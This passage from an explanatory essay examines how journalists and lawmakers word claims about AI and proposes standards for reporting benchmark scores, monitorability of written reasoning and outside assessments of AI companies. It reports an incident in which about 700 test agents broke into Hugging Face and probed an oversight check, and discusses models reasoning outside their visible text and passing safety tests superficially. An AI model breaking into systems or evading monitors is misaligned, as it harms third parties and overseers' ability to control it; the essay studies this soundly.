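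For "artificial intelligence", Bender and Inie recommend "probabilistic automation", which they say fits many but not all of the products sold under the name. Bender's own encyclopedia article on the term lists programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. The phrase leaves out chess programs that choose moves by fixed rules, without probabilities, yet it covers slot machines, which nobody calls AI. It is also long for a headline, at 24 characters compared with two for "AI". It is better to follow their other suggestion and name the particular product or its function whenever possible.

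They propose replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", a term they like partly because its acronym sounds disgusting. They are open to other ideas, and a better term is needed. "Unverified" is wrong for an agent whose work a proof checker examines line by line. "Manipulator" usually describes a scheming person, so it suggests an unpleasant human trait in a term meant to remove human traits.

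Plain words can also be false. In *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?*, James Lewis, a technology policy fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, suggests replacing headlines about AI going rogue with "company accidentally miscodes AI tool", and calls this version less compelling but accurate. Developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line, so "miscodes" wrongly suggests that a programmer typed a faulty instruction. OpenAI's failures in July included impossible tasks and a shared package store that let supposedly isolated agents communicate. "Company fails to isolate AI agents" would be just as plain and would identify one of those failures.

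EPIC suggests the safer sentence "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" instead of "The chatbot changed its mind." EPIC's wording is true but vague, since the outputs might have come from one conversation or from a thousand users. "The chatbot first recommended the drug, then advised against it" would be more informative without mentioning a mind.

EPIC weakens its case by basing it on predictions about ability. In January 2026, it wrote that evidence did not support the industry's claim that language models can meaningfully act as "agents". Six months later, about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face. Readers who noticed might have dismissed EPIC's advice about wording along with the prediction, although the advice doesn't depend on it.

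### Rules for laws and newsrooms

Some of the best arguments for replacing human words concern law, because length matters less in a statute than in a headline. Brookings compares a contract for a system that can "see an apple" with one that specifies the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerated error. A buyer can tell when the system has failed only under the second contract. A law could replace "AI verifies identity" with details of which contractor runs a face-matching program, who trained it, on what data, and how close a match must be.

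Brookings would also reserve "decide" for people and institutions. Under that rule, if a program rejects a benefit claim, the law should hold that the agency decided. This settles who has to answer for the rejection, but in a news report the same wording could suggest that an official considered the case. If nobody reviewed it, the reporter should therefore say so.

In October 2026, a reader asked Columbia Journalism Review what to write instead of human-like descriptions. Anika Collier Navaroli repeated AP's instruction to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect. She also recommended asking experts, for example colleagues with degrees in statistics or computer science, and reading critics such as Bender and the artist Eryk Salvaggio. Technical colleagues can catch a sentence that misdescribes how a model works. Shevlin, for one, disputes the view of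 AI that these critics share, so a reporter who takes Navaroli's advice should also consult someone who disagrees with them.

Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* describes a mistake that AP's instruction might have prevented. Reuters had asked xAI about its chatbot Grok, which had generated a sexualised image of two young girls. The press office replied with a stock insult. The journalists also found a post on X, signed "Sincerely, Grok", that expressed deep regret and promised a review by xAI, and they apparently mistook it for a fuller company statement. A ban on "Grok apologised" would have helped a little, but asking who at xAI had approved the text would have exposed the mistake immediately.

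### Keeping the words and defining them

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* allows mental words when the writer separates what a system does from claims about what lies behind it. Its own examples show that this distinction is hard to draw. It prefers "the AI system's output contains that answer" to "the AI system knows the answer", but the preferred wording is also true of a model that lists all four options of a multiple-choice question. "The system answered correctly in 19 of 20 attempts" is closer to what people usually mean by "knows", and a reader can check it.

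Some people want more human language about AI. Hurley quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as Roon, who thinks avoiding it at all costs is now more dangerous than using it. He suggests that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future. That picture may help people guess what agents will do next, but reporters also have to tell readers which parts of it are supported by evidence.

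### One paragraph, four ways

The first paragraph below is an invented news item about the July attack, in the style of much of the coverage. The others are the same story rewritten to follow three of the proposals.

| Approach | Paragraph | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like original | Rogue AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined in. They believed a secret judge was watching them and wanted to learn how to fool it. There was no judge. | 46 |
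| AP | AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. One found working passwords, and by the next day agents were running code on the company's servers. About 700 took part, mostly to get information about an automatic check that OpenAI had never switched on. The break-in could affect anyone who keeps models or data on the platform. | 69 |
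| Bender and Inie | In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of probabilistic, unverified software manipulators whose success condition was to output a piece of data from a target program. About 700 of them ran commands without permission on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Much of their text output was about a check on their transcripts, which OpenAI had never switched on. | 63 |
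| Defined mental words | About 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The agents believed that a program was checking their transcripts, in the sense that their plans and messages consistently took such a check for granted. Most were trying to find out how it worked. OpenAI had never switched it on. | 60 |

The original is the easiest to read and the least accurate. "Rogue" and "escaped" suggest a revolt, and "secret judge" describes software as a person. The original also leaves out OpenAI's role, apart from where the test happened.

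Most of the improvement in the AP version comes from added facts, such as what OpenAI was testing and how quickly the agents got in. But the phrase "to get information" still gives the agents a purpose. A strict editor might delete it for attributing a human characteristic to them, and readers would then not learn why the agents attacked a company unrelated to the test.

Bender and Inie's vocabulary puts OpenAI first, which is an improvement. But the paragraph leaves readers to guess how the check and the attack are connected, because the obvious connection is that the agents were trying to learn about it. Most people would stop at "software manipulators", and the rest might picture malware that OpenAI had released deliberately.

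The last version explains the attack best and shows readers the evidence behind "believed". Its weakness is the long definition in the middle, which a headline writer would drop. "The agents acted as if a program were checking their transcripts" conveys the same meaning in eleven words and doesn't need a definition. Adding that sentence to the AP version would probably produce the best paragraph.

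### Whether anyone has tested the rules on readers

Researchers have tested milder versions of these rules. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, which Inie co-wrote, found that plain product descriptions produced about as much trust as human-like ones. Hou and colleagues tested wording closer to what EPIC and Brookings propose, since some of their plain passages say that companies use the systems. They also found little or no immediate effect on opinions. But their plain texts kept familiar terms such as "AI" and "large language models", so the experiment did not test Bender and Inie's vocabulary.

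Two other findings suggest that some changes of wording do matter. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports Petersen and Almor's finding that describing AI as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. Hou and colleagues found no such shift, but their participants judged accidents that the texts had not described. The first two findings concern the name or role a text gives the whole system, which may affect readers more than individual verbs do.

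None of these experiments tested whether plain wording is harder to understand, which is the most common complaint about it. Hou and colleagues gave each version of their texts on language models to 200 people and excluded those who failed a comprehension test, which left 175 readers of the human-like version and 162 of the plain one. This hints that plain wording is harder to understand, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the texts on recommendation systems showed almost no gap (191 and 190). If plain wording does reduce comprehension, the effect was small for these texts, which kept the familiar terms. It could be much larger for texts that replace those terms with phrases like "probabilistic, unverified software manipulators".

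## Proposed standards for reporting AI capabilities

The news item about the July attack improved mostly because facts were added, and a test score needs them too. "80% on PencilBench" tells readers little unless they know which version of the model was tested, how many attempts it had, which problems it failed and who the children were. Since 2019, researchers and government agencies have drawn up several lists of what should accompany a score, each meant to prevent a different misreading.

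### Breaking up the average

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document in which developers state what a model is for, what data they used, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A program that recognises 95% of faces may do much worse on dark-skinned women, and a buyer who sees only the average will not learn this until customers complain. AI companies still call their reports on new models "model cards" or "system cards", though these are now many pages long and also cover dangerous abilities.

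Ryan Burnell and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in 2023, but about tasks. They wanted researchers to break results down by the features that make a problem easy or hard, and to publish the result for every question so that others can look for patterns. Suppose that 140 of the 200 PencilBench problems involve whole packs, while the other 60 require buying more pencils than the customer needs (13 pencils in packs of 3 means 5 packs). If the model gets 133 of the first kind right and 27 of the second, its overall score is 80%, but it scores 95% on the first kind and 45% on the second.

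Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions, in 2024 for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields, such as medicine. It is mainly meant to prevent leakage, which occurs when information about the test gets into the training data. If scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, a program can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. The checklist also requires authors to state which population their claim covers.

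### STREAM and NIST's guidance

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers may prefer a low score on these tests because it makes the model easier to release, and careless testing can produce one. A model that refuses half of the questions or runs out of tokens looks less capable than it is. Under the standard, developers therefore describe how they tried to get the model's best performance. They also describe how they built and scored the test, how people did on it and how they interpret the results. A grader gives the report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

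*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on sample questions and testing conditions. The reports came out before the standard, so the findings reflect ordinary practice, not compliance.

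The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader, voluntary guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. The draft has evaluators define what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark that fits. This order guards against running whatever test is popular and deciding afterwards what it measured.

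*NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton University, argues that the draft concentrates on accuracy and should treat reliability as equally important. Two models can both score 80% on 200 problems, one by always solving the same 160 and the other by having an 80% chance of solving each. A shop could give the first model only the kinds of problems it can solve, but would have to check every answer from the second.

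NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from several countries, issued a best-practice document for evaluations in July 2026. The document explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents (NAAIMES, 2026). An evaluator could therefore follow all of it and still interpret "160 of 200 pencil problems" as "reasons better than children" and publish that as a headline.

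Kevin Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025 and used it to review 115 existing baselines. The checklist covers who the people were, how researchers recruited them, and whether they were given the same tasks and instructions as the model. OpenAI's bar exam claim would have looked less impressive if its report had stated that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam.

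### Two margins for one score

NIST's other recent publication on benchmarks, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is about uncertainty. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from the accuracy it would have on all questions of that kind. Executive Gov notes that the two can differ and need different calculations.

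PencilBench shows why. Suppose the company runs all 200 problems five times. The model always solves 148 of them, never solves 28, and solves the remaining 24 about half the time, which averages 80%. If the question is how it would do on these same problems again, only the 24 unpredictable ones create any uncertainty:

margin = 1.96 × √(Σ p(1 − p) / (n² × k))

Here p is the model's chance of solving each problem, n is the number of problems and k is the number of runs. The sum is 24 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6, so the margin is 1.96 × √(6 / 200,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The margin for how the model would do on new pencil problems is 5.1 points, because the choice of problems adds uncertainty too.

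| | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for these 200 problems | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Margin for pencil problems in general | 5.5 points | 5.1 points |

Repeating the test cuts the first margin by more than half but barely changes the second. A company that reports "80% ± 1.1" has calculated correctly, but most readers will assume the figure applies to pencil problems in general.

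Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the AI models together. NIST illustrates the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that it often gives more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. Because the method depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies, authors who use it also have to disclose those assumptions.

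### What developers disclose about written reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five disclosures to show whether a model's written reasoning can be taken at face value, which none of the standards above was designed to do. Davies and Bearman are concerned with safety, since a company can catch a misbehaving agent by reading its reasoning only if the reasoning is informative. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

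| Question | What developers should disclose | What all three disclose now |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still need written reasoning for complex problems? | Full reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Part |
| Is the reasoning still in readable human language? | Average readability on a scale from 0 to 4 | Part |
| Does it reflect the model's actual reasoning? | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test | Part |
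| Does the monitoring system catch dangerous behaviour? | Share of harmful behaviours that escape it | Part |
| How much does reading the reasoning help? | Monitoring results with actions only, reasoning only, and both | All |

The first question is included because a model can keep writing long texts while doing more of its reasoning outside them. Journalists have reported that GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that lets it reason more without writing it down, though OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this.

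For the third question, Davies and Bearman want three kinds of test, because no single one catches every problem. The first two are hint tests and tests that change or delete steps. In the last, researchers reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and check whether accuracy falls, which would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information. Developers should report all three on several subjects, before and after the later stages of training.

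No leading developer reports such a set. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results but measure different things, and Google DeepMind studies the subject in separate research but does not cover it systematically in its safety reports. Customers who are shown a model's "thinking" by one of these companies therefore have little basis for judging how far the text reflects what produced the answer.

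Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item. That is partly a result of how they chose the items, since one of the five criteria they used to score 21 candidates gave the highest marks to information that some developers already provide. The companies have also reported four of the five items only partially. Even the "all" in the last row looks generous, because the article describes Anthropic's results as a comparison with and without reasoning on one test, while the proposal calls for three conditions across standard scenarios.

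The proposal leaves the choice of tests to developers, so that they can use the best available methods and have less opportunity to train for a known test. But Davies and Bearman also complain that companies' current results are hard to compare directly, and letting developers choose their tests will not fix that. As a compromise, every developer could run one common test and add others of its own.

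OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability." Disclosure didn't prevent the decline, but readers at least know to rely less on the model's written reasoning than on that of earlier models.

### A report for one score

The table fills in a short report for PencilBench, combining the main requirements of these proposals. All the details are invented.

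| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| System | Model P-2, version of 3 November, without a calculator, code or web access |
| Settings | One answer per attempt, up to 4,000 tokens, five attempts at each problem; "$1.60" and "160 cents" both count as right |
| Tasks | 200 problems about the price of pencils in packs, written by company staff after training ended and never published |
| Result | 80% overall; 95% on 140 problems with whole packs, 45% on 60 problems with pencils left over |
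| Human baseline | 40 ten-year-olds from one school, same problems, no calculators, one attempt: 70% on average |
| Uncertainty | ± 1.1 points for these problems, ± 5.1 points for similar ones; about ± 6 points for the children |
| Failures | The model never solved 28 problems; 26 of them involved leftover pencils, and it usually charged for part of a pack |
| Written reasoning | Not tested for faithfulness |
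| Outside check | None |
| Claim allowed | "P-2 solved 80% of our pencil problems, compared with 70% for 40 pupils at one school. It often failed when packs did not divide evenly." |

The headline "AI now reasons better than children" was based on a comparison between one version of one model and 40 pupils at a single school. "Reasons" could refer to how the model reached its answers, which nobody tested, or to its performance on other kinds of problems, which the benchmark doesn't contain. The headline also omits the most useful finding, that a shop shouldn't let this model calculate orders with leftover pencils. A more accurate headline would be "AI model beats 40 pupils at pencil sums but makes mistakes with leftovers".

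A company could fill in most of this report from its own records. The children are the expensive part.

### Who checks the report

A completed form is reliable only if the people who fill it in are. One check is NIST's voluntary programme, which runs submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks. Government testing is also often voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute.

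Checking claims about safety or a company's internal work requires more access than testing a finished model. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After the July attack, two companies went further and let outsiders work inside the company.

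On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) quotes the conditions, including Anthropic's promise not to veto publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

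| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, about as much as Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved employees | A handful of models with their full reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| What the company can hold back | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Non-public information, and every result on models used only inside OpenAI |
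| What the assessor may reveal | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI is not allowed to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

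Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI approves the staff, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report. Transluce will also publish which access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, and will document the restrictions using AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of independent evaluations. Readers need this information about the evaluation as much as they need the score.

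In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that nobody can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. OpenAI can also affect when findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole, which criminals could use, but harder to justify for an exaggerated score.

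### What redaction did to one finding

METR published its first major findings about Anthropic's internal research on 5 November. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader scope than the set categories in its October announcement.

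A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), explaining that the material could help competitors. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request distinguishes between withholding information from competitors and withholding it from everyone, which companies tend to treat as the same thing.

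Outside access still gave the public an assessment it wouldn't otherwise have had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers have to trust METR for part of this assessment, but that is better than having only the company's account.

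### When exaggeration is illegal

American law sets a minimum standard for some claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the program was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, because the underlying model's developers had trained it for academic writing. The advertisement is a real case of the PencilBench problem, in which a score for one kind of task is presented as a score for all of them. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

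DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had no human baseline for this claim because it had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. In early 2025, a final order required the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its product performs as well as a human lawyer without evidence.

In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had told investors that its drive-through system eliminated human order-taking, although most orders needed a person's help.

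All five companies settled, so no court ruled in these cases on how much evidence an AI claim needs. Regulators can also reverse their decisions, as the FTC did in December 2025 when it set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The White House had previously told the FTC to review orders that burden AI development. The Rytr order concerned what people could do with the product rather than what the company had said about its abilities, so the rule against false performance claims remains intact.

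Regulators can enforce the law against a claim such as "98% accurate" much more easily than against one such as "understands your business", because they can test a number. The law covers advertisements and statements to investors, so a misleading research paper usually falls outside it unless a company uses the paper to sell something.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Good reporting can be expensive. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and paying a skilled professional $100 an hour to attempt one 27-hour task costs $2,700, even if they don't finish it. A university group may not have that money. But reporting the model's version, the number of attempts and the kinds of failure costs almost nothing. A missing human baseline also does little harm if a paper doesn't compare its model with people. Standards could require everyone to report the cheap items, and require the expensive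 ones only when a paper's claims depend on them.

The need for secrecy is a more serious problem. Publishing every question and answer, as Burnell and colleagues wanted, can contaminate the next model's training data, and questions about weapons may be dangerous to publish. In both cases, an author can publish a few examples and let an outsider check the rest, provided the outsider is allowed to report what the company withheld.

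People also tend to fill in the easy parts of a checklist. A 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face found that developers completed the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Readers who want to know where a model fails will therefore often find the limitations section blank.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to the talk of auditing AI companies because auditors need standardised claims and settled methods, and neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to pass them. An outsider with the problems, the model and an answer key could check most of the PencilBench report in an afternoon, but nobody has an equivalent way to check the claim that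 a model would never try to undermine human control.
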